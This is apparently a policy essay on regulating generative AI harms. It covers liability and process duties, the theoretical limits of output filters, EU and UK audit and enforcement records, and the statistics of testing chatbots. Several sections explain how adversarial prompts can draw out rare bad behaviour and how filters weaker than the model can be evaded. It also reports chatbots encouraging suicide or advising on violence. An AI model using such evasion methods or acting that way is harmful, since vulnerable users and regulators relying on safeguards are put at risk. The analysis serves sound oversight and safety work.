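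Under-enforcement of this kind is likely for generative AI. A woman may never learn that a colleague has made a fake nude of her, and a grieving family may not know that their son had confided in a chatbot. The makers of nudification apps are often small firms that could not pay large damages even if a victim found them. An output rule enforced by fines has the same weakness if regulators rarely see the forbidden output, though a regulator with access to company records could find more cases than victims do.

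Large AI developers can usually afford to pay damages, and they know far more about their models than any regulator, so liability suits them better. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), finds that using both tools is generally better than relying on either alone. A regulator can set a minimum that suits most companies, while the fear of lawsuits gives those with unusual risks a reason to do more. On that reasoning, following a code of practice should not protect a company from every claim for damages, because a fully protected company would have no reason to go beyond the code.

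### Audits that check the paperwork

Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1999) offers the best-known warning about process duties. Power, an accounting scholar, argues that audits spread because politicians and the public demanded accountability, but that they demanded more than audits could deliver. Organisations then reshaped their work so that auditors could check it, and auditors increasingly examined a company's internal controls instead of the results those controls were supposed to produce.

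An auditor could confirm that a chatbot company has a suicide policy, that a senior manager signed it and that 98 percent of staff completed the training, even if the chatbot gives terrible advice. The audit may also do some harm if the people who could have improved the safeguards spend their time preparing documents.

Power's later work is less pessimistic. Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, concludes that auditing does not inherently undermine the value of an organisation's work and may add to it. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, presents the 2019 model as an answer to critics of the original theory. Paperwork can also be useful as evidence. If testers reported that a chatbot encouraged suicide and a manager released it anyway, the written record may be the only proof that the company knew.

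The EU's audit rules for very large platforms are another partial answer, because auditors must run tests as well as read documents. Power's warning is strongest where auditors test only the controls or a company chooses easy benchmarks for itself. Field studies are a better guide than theory to how often this happens. For example, Coglianese and Nash (2005), in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, report real improvements but think the results are too unreliable for such strategies to be the main means of environmental protection.

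### Can a filter catch every forbidden output?

These theories mostly assume that a company can comply if it spends enough. Complying with a strict output rule would require a perfect filter, one that blocks every forbidden output and also passes every permitted one, since a filter that blocks everything is easy to build but useless.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that a perfect filter is impossible for many rules about meaning. Their clearest case is computer code, which language models write in large quantities. Suppose a rule forbids programs that delete a user's files:

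1. Some programs will delete the files only if a long calculation comes to an end.
2. To classify every such program correctly, the filter must know whether each calculation will end.
3. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can answer that question for all programs.
4. The filter must therefore get some programs wrong.

Rice's theorem (1953) extends this argument to every rule about what programs compute that permits some programs and forbids others. Whether a program complies with such a rule is undecidable, which means that no procedure can answer the question correctly for every program. Some cases are still easy, such as a one-line program that prints "hello" and clearly deletes nothing.

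The proof assumes unlimited memory and texts of unlimited length. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem therefore does not technically apply to real computers, and they offer another result for texts of limited length. This result assumes that a model can carry out any text transformation a user describes, and that a text counts as forbidden if its recipient can recover forbidden content from it. Under these assumptions, a filter without information about what the recipient knows has no consistent basis for passing some texts and blocking others, so it must permit everything or nothing.

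That conclusion depends on an unusually broad definition of a forbidden text. Most laws about content concern what an ordinary reader or viewer would understand. A fake nude is harmful because people can see what it shows, and a filter can look for the same thing. Glukhov and colleagues still recommend safeguards that treat misuse as a security problem, with access controls and user monitoring. These are closer to a process duty than to a guarantee about outputs.

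*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives a more exact condition. For a model that could produce any text of any length, a perfect filter exists if and only if the rule is decidable. A ban on listed phrases is decidable because software can search for them. A requirement that every file carry a record of its origin is also decidable. If a rule is undecidable, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts, and any filter that stops all the forbidden texts also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

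Amer and colleagues show that a filter can get infinitely many texts wrong and still rarely fail, because those texts may almost never occur. For any small error rate, such as one in a million, some finite collection of texts accounts for all but that fraction of what the model produces in ordinary use. A filter could pass the permitted texts in this collection and block everything else. It would let nothing forbidden through and would block a permitted text less than once in a million outputs. This design is impractical because someone would have to judge every text in the collection, but it proves that a filter can have a very low failure rate even though the problem is undecidable.

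A limit on length also changes the result. If a model's answers cannot exceed 100 tokens, there are finitely many forbidden answers, so a complete list of them would in principle be a perfect filter. Nobody could write that list, because there are $10^{500}$ possible texts of that length, but the theorem doesn't rule out a shorter method that gives the same results.

All of these theorems also require a rule that divides texts precisely into forbidden and permitted ones. A ban on text that "encourages suicide" does not do this, because two judges may disagree about whether it covers a bleak poem, and no amount of computing power can settle which judge is right. For many legal rules, this vagueness will cause problems long before undecidability does.

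### Rare behaviour can return

Training a model to refuse makes forbidden answers rarer. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, ask whether rarity is enough to protect a model from deliberate misuse. They treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved one:

$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+.$$

Here $P$ gives the probability of each text, $P_-$ is the badly behaved part, $P_+$ is the well-behaved part and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad part before a user has typed anything. Training can make $\alpha$ tiny. But a language model adapts to the text it is given, so the weights change during a conversation and the bad part's weight can grow.

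Wolf and colleagues prove that, as long as $\alpha$ is above zero, some prompt will make the whole model behave almost as badly as $P_-$. The prompt needs to be no longer than about

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}+\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\ln 4\right)$$

sentences, where $\beta$ measures how different the two parts are and $\epsilon$ is how closely the model's behaviour must approach that of the bad part. The important feature is the logarithm. In experiments with models from the Llama family, the researchers estimated $\beta$ at between 5 and 20. At those values, making the bad part a million times rarer lengthens the prompt in the theorem by fewer than three sentences.

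The theorem makes strong assumptions. The two parts must remain distinguishable however long the text becomes, and the bad part must behave badly after every prompt. Wolf and colleagues could not extract the two parts from a real model, so they used a specially trained copy in place of the bad part. They tested old models for traits such as agreeableness, but not for encouragement of suicide. The theorem also does not cover behaviour that a model lacks entirely, or separate filters and account bans.

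It also does not show that ordinary users will often see bad answers, since the prompts that produce them may be ones that nobody is likely to write. A chatbot could encourage suicide in one in ten million ordinary conversations and still do so regularly for someone trying to make it happen. A performance standard therefore needs to specify whether it limits the failure rate in ordinary use or the failure rate under attack.

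### Filters that are weaker than the model

A company could respond by leaving the model unchanged and using filters to check every input and output. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) identifies limits on this approach that come from the amount of computation a filter needs, even where a perfect filter exists in principle.

Companies want a filter to use much less computation than the model it protects. Ball and colleagues prove that some models have harmful prompts that no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish from innocent ones. Their proof assumes, as is common in cryptography, that some puzzles take a minimum amount of computing time, with no shortcut. If working out what a request means takes more computation than the filter can use, the filter cannot detect whether the request is harmful, but the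 model can still act on it.

They prove a similar result for outputs whose harm is hard to recognise, such as a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain kinds of client. This result holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. They note that an output filter is trivial to build if it is easy to tell whether an output is harmful. The theorem therefore matters much less for fake nudes, which a person can recognise at a glance, than for discrimination hidden in a long plan.

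Ball and colleagues admit that the models in their proofs behave in a contrived way, but argue that weaknesses which once seemed artificial have led to real attacks, including the theft of more than $60 million from users of the Ethereum blockchain in 2016. That is a fair warning, but a theorem about some possible models does not establish that filters fail on the models people use. Their conclusion that external filters cannot achieve safety is too strong if "safety" means an acceptably low failure rate.

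The theorem gives regulators a reason to look beyond filters. A company that relies on a single filter has a weaker case than one that has also trained its model to refuse. The EU's list of possible safeguards for image generators already includes both filters and refusal training.

### Newer results and partial guarantees

Several papers since late 2025 extend these limits. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) considers a checker that accepts a case only if it can formally prove that the case complies with a policy. Any fixed checker of this kind will fail to certify some compliant cases because they are too complex for its proof system. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves that no general procedure can certify the safety of highly capable systems infallibly, completely and in a practical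 amount of time.

A regulator can still have a useful procedure if it gives up one of those three properties. It can accept a small chance of approving an unsafe system, or reject some safe systems because their developers cannot prove them safe. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) accepts that some restricted systems and properties may be possible to verify.

*BEAVER* (2025) describes a method that gives a limited guarantee for a single prompt. The method explores the tree of possible answers, always extending the most probable unfinished one, and stops when every unfinished answer has a probability below a chosen tolerance. By then it has found every complete answer more probable than the tolerance and can check each one against the rule. This works well for short answers, but a long answer usually has a tiny probability because so many small variations are possible.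 Thousands of forbidden answers could therefore each fall below the tolerance and still add up to a substantial risk.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) calculates the best result that any training method could achieve for a given starting model and measure of good behaviour. In principle, a regulator could use this limit to judge whether a company's safeguards were close to the best available. However, the calculation relies on an ideal measure of good behaviour, and people disagree about what that measure should be for political bias.

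Amer and colleagues recommend that rules about meaning set a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and kind of attacker. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) similarly propose that a public authority decide what probability of failure is acceptable and for which inputs, and that engineers use statistical tests to check whether a system stays below it. They borrow the idea from aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours.

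Levy and Perl say that no major framework has yet defined acceptable risk in measurable terms. China's 90 percent threshold is at least a partial exception. They demonstrated their own method on an automatic braking system, not a chatbot, and it does not cover deliberate attacks. A certificate of this kind could show that a chatbot is reliable for ordinary users, but not that it would withstand deliberate misuse.

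### Certifying before, judging afterwards

If a law required a company to prove before launch that its general-purpose chatbot would never encourage suicide, no company could supply the proof. Whether an answer encourages suicide depends on its meaning, so a list of banned phrases would not be enough, and tests can cover only a tiny share of possible conversations. The theorems do not rule out a perfect filter for answers of limited length, but nobody knows how to build one or confirm that it is perfect.

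A company can give a stronger guarantee if it limits what its system can do. Amer and colleagues show that software can enforce a ban on particular actions perfectly if it can check every action before it happens and stop it. A company could therefore guarantee that an AI agent will never make a payment above £100, even if it cannot guarantee what the agent will write.

Judging a single answer after the event is much easier than ruling out every bad answer in advance. A court has the text, the rest of the conversation and perhaps evidence of how the reader responded, and it does not need a method that would give the right verdict on every other text. Amer and colleagues prove an exact version of this asymmetry for programs. A procedure can confirm that any harmful program is harmful by running it until it does harm, but no procedure can confirm that every safe program is safe, because a program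 that has done no harm so far may still do so later.

An output rule can therefore be worth having even though no company can promise perfect compliance. If a company must pay damages for each forbidden output, it has a reason to improve its safeguards for as long as that costs less than the damages it would avoid. A prison sentence for a single failure, which Baroness Kidron's clause would have allowed, offers no such trade-off. Since many victims never discover the harm or cannot sue, a process duty is still needed alongside liability.

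Liability after the fact also requires a clear definition of the forbidden output. Lifelike nude images of an identifiable woman without her consent can be defined clearly enough, as can messages urging a desperate user to kill himself. A general ban on political bias would be too vague, because a company would learn what neutrality required only when a court ruled that it had fallen short.

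## How process regulation has worked in practice

The best statistical evidence on process duties comes from factories. In the early 1990s, fourteen US states passed laws that required factories to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals. The Massachusetts law, for example, required managers to study their own production and write a plan, but it set no emission limits and prescribed no equipment.

### Plans that cut pollution

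Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to find out whether these laws made a difference. A plant's pollution also changes with its output, its technology and other regulations, so comparing the years before and after a law would be misleading. The usual solution is to subtract the change at plants that the laws did not cover:

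$$\text{effect}=(\text{change at covered plants})-(\text{change at other plants}).$$

If covered plants cut their yearly releases by an average of 100,000 pounds and similar plants elsewhere by 70,000, the difference of 30,000 pounds is attributed to the laws.

Bennear found that covered plants cut their releases by more than other plants did, even though the laws set no limit on pollution. Coglianese and Nash, describing an earlier version of her research, put the difference at nearly 60,000 pounds. Covered plants were also more likely to change their production so that it created less waste.

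One explanation is that planning makes managers look for savings they would otherwise miss. A manager who has to trace where a plant's solvent goes may discover that the plant is paying for solvent that evaporates. Participants at the conference that Coglianese and Nash describe thought this effect was limited, because the largest improvements need heavy investment or a different business strategy, and a planning requirement alone rarely persuades a company to pay for either. The same problem could be serious for chatbots. A company may discover that long, intimate conversations put vulnerable users at risk, but if those conversations also keep customers subscribed, a safer design would cost it money.

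In *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, Bui and Kapon (2011) studied a looser group of state programmes, which offered technical help, seminars, grants and awards. Some states also charged filing fees or penalised plants that failed to report. Using 16 years of data on nearly 6,500 plants, they estimated that the programmes cut the average plant's yearly releases by 11 to 15 percent. Plants also responded to the fees and penalties, but only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. If AI companies behave the same way, a duty to reduce several risks will mainly reduce the ones a regulator can check.

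The contents of a plan matter too. Ranson, Cox and colleagues, in *The Impact of Pollution Prevention on Toxic Environmental Releases*, analysed 334,000 projects by American plants to reduce pollution at its source. The average project cut releases of the chemicals it targeted by 9 to 16 percent in its first year. Changing the raw materials had a large effect, but better inventory control, such as clearer labels and using materials before they expired, had no detectable effect. An inspector who only read the plans might have given both kinds of project equal credit.

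### Plans that changed little

Other studies are less encouraging. In a later review of systems for managing environmental risk, Coglianese and Nash (2006) cite a study of British industrial sites. Sites with such systems kept better records and trained workers better than similar sites without them, but they had just as many accidents and enforcement actions. American car assembly plants with these systems polluted as much as those without. Most of the other studies in the review found some improvement, but many of the companies had adopted a system voluntarily, and such companies may already care more about pollution than their competitors do.

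Improvements made before a programme began can also be mistaken for its effects. In 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency started a voluntary programme for metal finishers, and about 300 firms joined. They could show that they polluted less than in 1992, but Coglianese and Nash report that much of the improvement had happened before the programme began. A chatbot company could make its progress look better in the same way, by comparing this year's model with one from 2023.

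Case studies give some idea of why a good plan can fail. Gunningham and Sinclair (2009), in *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation*, examined two Australian mining companies. At one, head office had a single set of safety systems and standards, but the mines carried them out differently, and much depended on whether workers trusted their managers. The other struggled to bring independent sites under central control, and outside regulation could not change behaviour at a site whose culture did not support it. Gunningham and Sinclair describe "ritualistic responses", in which a site follows the required procedures without working more safely.

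A similar gap can exist within an AI company. Its policy team may write a careful assessment of the risk to suicidal users while its product team trains the model to keep conversations going. A regulator who interviews only the policy team could wrongly conclude that the company is managing that risk well.

Compulsory schemes seem to do better than voluntary ones. Gunningham and Sinclair quote an earlier conclusion by Coglianese and Nash that compulsory schemes have the "clearest and strongest effects", though that conclusion rested on a small body of evidence. The evidence has not become much clearer since. Bennear and Coglianese's *Flexible Environmental Regulation* (2012) reviewed process duties alongside emissions trading, voluntary agreements and other flexible tools, and concluded that many of them can work sometimes and to some degree. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations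 for High-Hazard Industries* says that systematic research on which type of regulation works where is "lacking".

### A meat plant that failed its tests

Food safety is a closer parallel to generative AI, because a plant can follow its procedures and still sell unsafe food. It is one of the case studies from which Coglianese and Lazer conclude that management-based regulation can be effective.

The American meat rules of 1996 combined their process duty with a performance standard, which government inspectors enforced by testing the meat for salmonella. No more than 7.5 percent of ground beef samples could test positive. Supreme Beef, a Texas processor, failed three rounds of tests, and the Department of Agriculture moved to withdraw its inspectors, which would have closed the plant.

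In *Supreme Beef Processors v USDA* (2001), a federal appeals court ruled for the company. The statute required proof that conditions in Supreme Beef's own plant were insanitary, and the failed salmonella tests did not prove this because the salmonella could already have been in the meat the company bought.

A small firm that builds a companion app on another company's model could make the same argument. If its chatbot encourages suicide in a test, the weakness may have come from the model. A legislature that wants test results to count against such a firm should therefore make the firm responsible for the finished product, including parts bought from others.

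### What the factory studies had that AI lacks

Most importantly, Bennear had a measured outcome. Plants reported their releases in pounds to a public register every year. They supplied the figures themselves, and a pound of a mild irritant counted as much as a pound of a carcinogen, but the shared unit made quantities comparable across plants and years.

Nobody keeps a comparable register of harmful chatbot answers. Companies could start one, but they would first have to agree on what to count. If one company counts every answer that mentions a method of suicide and another counts only answers that recommend a method, their totals are barely comparable. The same problem arises within a single company if it changes its definition between reports.

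Bennear could also compare plants in states with planning laws to plants in states without them. The EU's Digital Services Act offers no equally convenient comparison, because its systemic risk duties apply to every very large platform. Researchers could compare platforms just above the threshold of 45 million users with those just below it, but only a couple of dozen services are designated, and they range from Wikipedia to pornography sites. It would therefore be hard to separate the law's effect statistically from the other differences between platforms.

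The register of toxic releases also began in 1987, before most of the planning laws, so researchers knew how much plants had polluted beforehand. The UK can still collect such a baseline for chatbots, because the government does not plan to extend the illegal content duties to them until 2027. Researchers could ask the main chatbots a fixed set of questions now and again after the duties begin. They could also test the same chatbots in countries without such duties, but if a company improved its safeguards worldwide because of British law, the comparison would understate the law's effect.

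### Two cycles of EU audits

Much of the evidence on the Digital Services Act consists of auditors' opinions, because there is no measured outcome. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two yearly audit cycles.

| | First cycle (reports from 2024) | Second cycle (reports from 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | 19 | 23 |
| Opinions on individual obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
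| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |
| Services with a negative opinion overall | 84% | 83% |

Negative opinions on individual obligations almost halved, but the share of services that failed overall barely moved, because one failed duty makes the whole audit opinion negative. If a platform had 30 obligations and an independent 6 percent chance of failing each one, its chance of failing at least one would be

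$$1-0.94^{30}\approx 84\%.$$

Platforms have more obligations than that, and failures tend to cluster on particular platforms, so the close match with the real figure is partly luck. But the calculation shows how 19 of 23 services could fail overall even though auditors were satisfied with most of what they examined that year. Only Stripchat, a live pornography site, received a fully positive result. Snapchat's result was positive with comments, and the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion.

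X's auditor gave no negative opinion on any individual obligation, but gave a negative opinion overall because the European Commission had so many investigations open. With a similar number of investigations open, the auditors of Facebook and Instagram withheld an overall opinion. Someone who read only the overall results would think X had done worse than Facebook, but the auditors may simply have followed different practices.

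KPMG calls the trend a "steady improvement", but it is an audit firm that works in this market, so it has an interest in presenting audits as useful. There is no reason to doubt its counting, but the result has several possible explanations. Platforms may have improved, auditors may have become more lenient or more familiar with the law, and four of the services in the second cycle had not been in the first. The averages also leave out the marketplace Temu and the pornography site XNXX, which owed audit reports but had not published them by December 2025.

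The three categories already add up to 100 percent, so the percentages also seem to leave out obligations on which an auditor could not reach a conclusion. If one auditor judges 11 of 100 obligations negatively and the next finds the evidence on five of those 11 inconclusive, the negative share falls to about 6 percent even though the platform has not changed. There is no evidence that this explains the whole fall, but auditors often reached no conclusion for Facebook and Instagram, mainly because of the open investigations, and for the fashion retailer Zalando, because evidence was lacking.

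Wikipedia was the only service without a negative opinion in the first audit cycle, but it had the highest share of them in the second. It seems unlikely that it went from the best-run large service in Europe to the worst in a year. Its auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law, and KPMG counted that opinion again for every obligation within the article, so a single negative opinion could be counted several times.

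The results are more informative about simple duties. Every service received a positive opinion on having a single point of contact for the authorities. At the other extreme, 43 percent of the audit reports gave a negative opinion on Article 16(5), which requires a service to promptly tell people who report content what it decided and how they can challenge the decision. An auditor can check that duty by sampling user reports and reading the replies.

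Systemic risk is harder to judge. KPMG found that the duties to assess and reduce it attracted an unusually large share of comments, which it attributed to the broad and subjective interpretation of Articles 34 and 35. Auditors of several social media platforms could not reach a conclusion on these duties while the Commission was investigating. The audits were therefore least informative about the duties that most resemble those proposed for generative AI.

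According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, the third cycle (2025–26) widens the scope to include the code of conduct on disinformation, for services that have signed it, and new rules on giving researchers access to data. Platforms can also use the Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting children as a benchmark. More specific benchmarks should make auditors' conclusions easier to compare, but they could also lead to more negative opinions on platforms that have not become any worse.

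### Auditing an algorithm by reading about it

An auditor can examine a company's controls or test what its service does. To check whether a platform answers user reports promptly, the auditor could confirm that a written procedure sets a deadline and that a manager monitors it, or time the answers to 200 real reports, which auditors call substantive testing. KPMG reports that Zalando's auditors never found the controls strong enough to rely on and did at least some substantive testing throughout. Some audit reports did not specify which method the auditor had used for each obligation.

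*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined how the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok tested three duties that depend on algorithms: letting users see and change how a platform recommends content, not showing children advertisements based on profiling, and not using sensitive data, such as religion or health, to target advertisements. It found that auditors tested the same duty in inconsistent ways and often without much technical depth.

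They trace the problem to financial auditing. Auditors inspect documents, interview managers, and watch or repeat a procedure, all at a particular moment. This works for a payroll system, because a control that stops duplicate payments in March will normally stop them in June. A recommendation algorithm responds to each user and changes as it collects data, so a check in March may reveal little about how it behaves in June. The same is true of a chatbot whose developer releases a new model every few months.

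Auditors also risk being misled if they rely on a platform's own account of its algorithm. Solarova and colleagues cite research finding that TikTok attached the explanation "You commented on similar videos" to 34 percent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

As a remedy, Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors test algorithms with simulated users, which the EU's audit rules already allow. To check compliance with the duty on advertising to children, an auditor could give fictional teenagers different interests and see whether the advertisements they receive differ accordingly. This would be a much better test than reading a policy, but small choices, such as how long each account stays online, can change the result. A strict common method might also suit one platform and miss the dangers of another.

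Platforms also choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor that wants to keep a client may be reluctant to criticise it. X changed its auditor after receiving critical opinions, but this is not evidence that the new auditor was lenient, since companies also change auditors for ordinary reasons such as price or expertise. Solarova and colleagues mention compulsory rotation and publicly funded auditors as possible remedies. With rotation, outsiders would at least not have to guess why a company had changed auditors.

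### From reports to investigations

Regulators can examine a company themselves rather than rely on an audit opinion. By KPMG's count in January 2026, the Commission had sent 58 requests for information under the Digital Services Act, most often about systemic risk. Fifteen led to investigations, of which five had reached preliminary findings, two had ended with binding commitments and one with a fine.

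Compact reports that the Commission's €120 million fine against X was for shortcomings in advertising transparency and for misleading users with its verification badges, not for a poor risk assessment. TikTok avoided a fine over its advertising transparency by promising changes, including a better public archive of advertisements. Both cases concerned fairly specific duties, and breaches of those are easier to prove than a failure to analyse a risk properly.

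In 2026 the Commission turned to the quality of risk assessments. In February it preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations could harm users' well-being. In the Commission's view, TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as the time children spent on the app at night.

On 3 December the European Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Meta, finding it in breach of the Digital Services Act over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). A typical advertisement uses an AI-generated video of a public figure who claims to have made money from an investment, and links to a fraudulent website. Millions of deceptive advertisements had been displayed billions of times in the EU.

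The Commission says that Meta's assessment did not properly cover how likely and severe this risk was, or the tactics that scammers used repeatedly. It also says that Meta's safeguards did too little to detect fake accounts that posted scam advertisements in bulk, and gave users poor tools for reporting them. The risk had remained "largely unchanged" over Meta's first four annual assessment reports. The findings are preliminary, and Meta can still reply before the Commission decides whether to impose a fine.

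The Commission's suggested measures are more specific than the law. They include verifying advertisers' identities, exchanging warnings with banks, and training human reviewers better. If Meta adopts them, a general duty to reduce risk will have become something close to a list of required measures, like one of Ofcom's codes but written for one company after the harm occurred.

Ofcom's early fines in the UK were mostly for failures that are easy to prove. In March 2025 it began collecting and reviewing the illegal content risk assessments of selected services. The message board 4chan did not hand over its assessment, and in October Ofcom fined it £20,000, plus £100 for each day of delay up to a limit. In March 2026 Ofcom fined 4chan another £520,000, of which only £50,000 was for failing to assess the risk of illegal content and most of the rest was for having no age checks. 4chan, which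 is based in the United States, has refused to pay.

The £55,000 fine that Baroness Kidron mentioned in the House of Lords was against Itai Tech, which ran a nudification site. Of that, £50,000 was for failing to keep children out and £5,000 was for not answering a request for information; none was for making fake nudes of women. The £1 million fine against AVS Group was also for inadequate age checks.

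An inspector can establish in minutes that a site has no age checks or that a company has not submitted a document, but proving that a 90-page risk assessment misjudged a danger takes much longer. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach even preliminary findings. An AI company might replace its main model several times in that period, so a regulator moving at that pace could rule on a product nobody uses any more.

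### Does the paperwork give regulators something to enforce?

A sceptic could use the Meta case to argue that process duties produce paperwork without reducing risk. By the Commission's account, Meta reported on scams every year while the danger stayed much the same, and the yearly audits did not force it to act. X received no negative audit opinion on any obligation while the Commission was investigating it on several fronts, and its risk reports left out its chatbot, Grok. Michael Power warned of a similar problem with audits that check only the paperwork.

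A defender of process duties would say that the Commission could bring the Meta case only because the duty existed. A rule against individual scam advertisements would have led to arguments over each one and whether Meta knew of it. Articles 34 and 35 instead allowed the Commission to object to the weak detection of fake accounts, which affects millions of advertisements. Meta's own reports also made it hard for the company to claim that it had not foreseen the danger. The Commission also used outside evidence, Meta's answers to its questions, and complaints forwarded by the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators.

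Both arguments are partly right, and the factory studies suggest how to reconcile them. Plants responded to penalties when regulators could check the chemical concerned. Coglianese and Nash also describe a project to clean up the Charles River in Boston, where the government set a goal for water quality and the inspections and enforcement that followed played a major part in the improvement. A process duty probably does little on its own when an honest plan would cost the company money. It is more useful when the regulator has its own evidence about the danger and enough staff to compare that evidence with the plan.

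Nobody has shown that the Digital Services Act or the Online Safety Act has reduced the harm it addresses, which leaves a large gap in the case for process regulation. A fall in negative audit opinions means that auditors' conclusions changed, not necessarily that harm fell. A rise in fines could mean that companies are behaving worse or that regulators are working harder. The Commission's figure of billions of views for scam advertisements cannot be used to work out how many views there would have been without the law, or how much money people lost.

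This problem is worse for chatbots. If fewer users of a chatbot took their own lives next year, the cause might be a better safeguard, a smaller or less vulnerable group of users, or chance, since such deaths are rare relative to the number of users. A count of dangerous answers would respond faster to a change in safeguards, but it would measure exposure to danger, not injury. For scam advertisements, Meta could usefully start by publishing how often it displayed them each year, using one fixed definition, so that readers could see whether the number had fallen.

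## What tests of models can show

Outsiders can count a chatbot's dangerous answers without the company's help. Testers send it requests, grade the answers and calculate a failure rate. The calculation is easy, but a regulator also has to judge how precise that rate is and whether it holds outside the test.

### From requests to a failure rate

To measure how often a chatbot encourages suicide when a user mentions suicidal thoughts, a regulator's testers first choose which requests to send it. A random sample gives every relevant message an equal chance of selection, while in a convenience sample, as Sekwenz and colleagues explain, researchers take whatever is easiest to get. Questions that testers invent are closer to a convenience sample and may not resemble what distressed people write.

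The testers then collect answers through the same website or app that the public uses. This matters because Cantor and colleagues found that direct answers to the riskiest questions were more than five times as common through the programming interface as on the companies' websites. Next, graders compare each answer with a written definition of encouraging suicide. If 12 of $n=1{,}000$ answers meet the definition, the estimated failure rate $\hat p$ is 1.2 percent, and a rough 95 percent confidence interval is

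$$\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}=0.012\pm0.007.$$

The true rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.9 percent. Luck is most likely to change the result of a test when a model's true rate is close to the pass mark. A model that gives acceptable answers 89 percent of the time would pass China's 90 percent test about one time in six if testers asked it 1,000 questions.

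The formula also assumes independent trials, and repeated answers to one question are not independent evidence about other questions. A tester who left out the one dangerous question that GPT-5.1 usually answered directly would have missed the problem, however often she repeated the others.

### What a clean result proves

A company will often want to report that its chatbot did not fail at all. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that still gives a clean result at least 5 percent of the time satisfies

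$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\quad\text{so}\quad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, which gives

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If a tester finds no failures in 10,000 trials, the statisticians' "rule of three" lets the tester say with 95 percent confidence that the true failure rate is below about 0.03 percent. For a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day, that still allows up to about 30,000 failures a day.

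| Clean trials | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows in 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

The real number of failures may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. At a penny for each answer and its grading, the test in the last row would cost £3 million, and the company would have to pay again after every significant change to the model.

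Testers can learn much more from the same number of trials by concentrating on dangerous requests. Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations, or 100,000 a day, involves suicidal thoughts. If testers draw all 10,000 trials from these conversations and find no failures, the result is consistent with at most about 30 failures a day among them.

A regulator can therefore check a performance standard of at most 1 dangerous answer in 1,000 to users in crisis, since 3,000 trials without a dangerous answer are enough. But a company whose true rate is only 1 in 10,000 would still have about a 26 percent chance of failing this test, because a single dangerous answer means failure. If the regulator instead ran 4,750 trials and permitted one dangerous answer, the public would have the same protection, but that company would fail only about 8 percent of the time.

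A company whose model fails too often can also pass a test by luck. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.03 percent has a 5 percent chance of completing 10,000 trials without a failure. If the company runs the whole test ten times, it has about a 40 percent chance of getting at least one run without a failure, which it could then publish. A regulator should ask for the results of every run, and preferably for the test plan before the first run.

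### Why real use may be worse

The rule of three applies to the kinds of requests that testers sampled, and people may write very different ones. Testers tend to write complete questions with a clear meaning, while a desperate person may write in fragments or slang. Levy and Perl cite research in which even minor changes in wording made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20 percent.

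Some users also look for failures. If each attempt has an independent 0.03 percent chance of success, a user who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 26 percent chance of getting at least one forbidden answer. A model with that failure rate could still produce no forbidden answers in 10,000 test trials. A determined user will probably do better still, because they can learn from each refusal what to try next. Red-teaming is a better guide to this danger than random sampling, but its results depend on the testers' skill and patience, so they don't give a failure rate for ordinary use.

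Long conversations are harder to test than single questions. *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a *Mother Jones* investigation into the school shooter in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, who had discussed mass violence with ChatGPT for months. A chatbot that refuses a blunt first question may answer the same question after weeks of friendly talk. Testers can simulate these long conversations, but each simulation takes many exchanges and counts as only one trial.

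Graders make mistakes too. If they recognise only a share $s$ of the failures in front of them, the upper limit after a clean test rises to

$$p\approx\frac{3}{sn}.$$

With $s=0.6$, 10,000 apparently clean trials are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.05 percent, or 50,000 failures a day instead of 30,000. Testers can estimate $s$ by hiding known bad answers among the answers being graded and measuring the share that graders find. This works less well when people disagree about which answers are bad. Sekwenz and colleagues note that even platforms with full access to their own data struggle to assemble a perfect reference sample, partly because judging violations is subjective.

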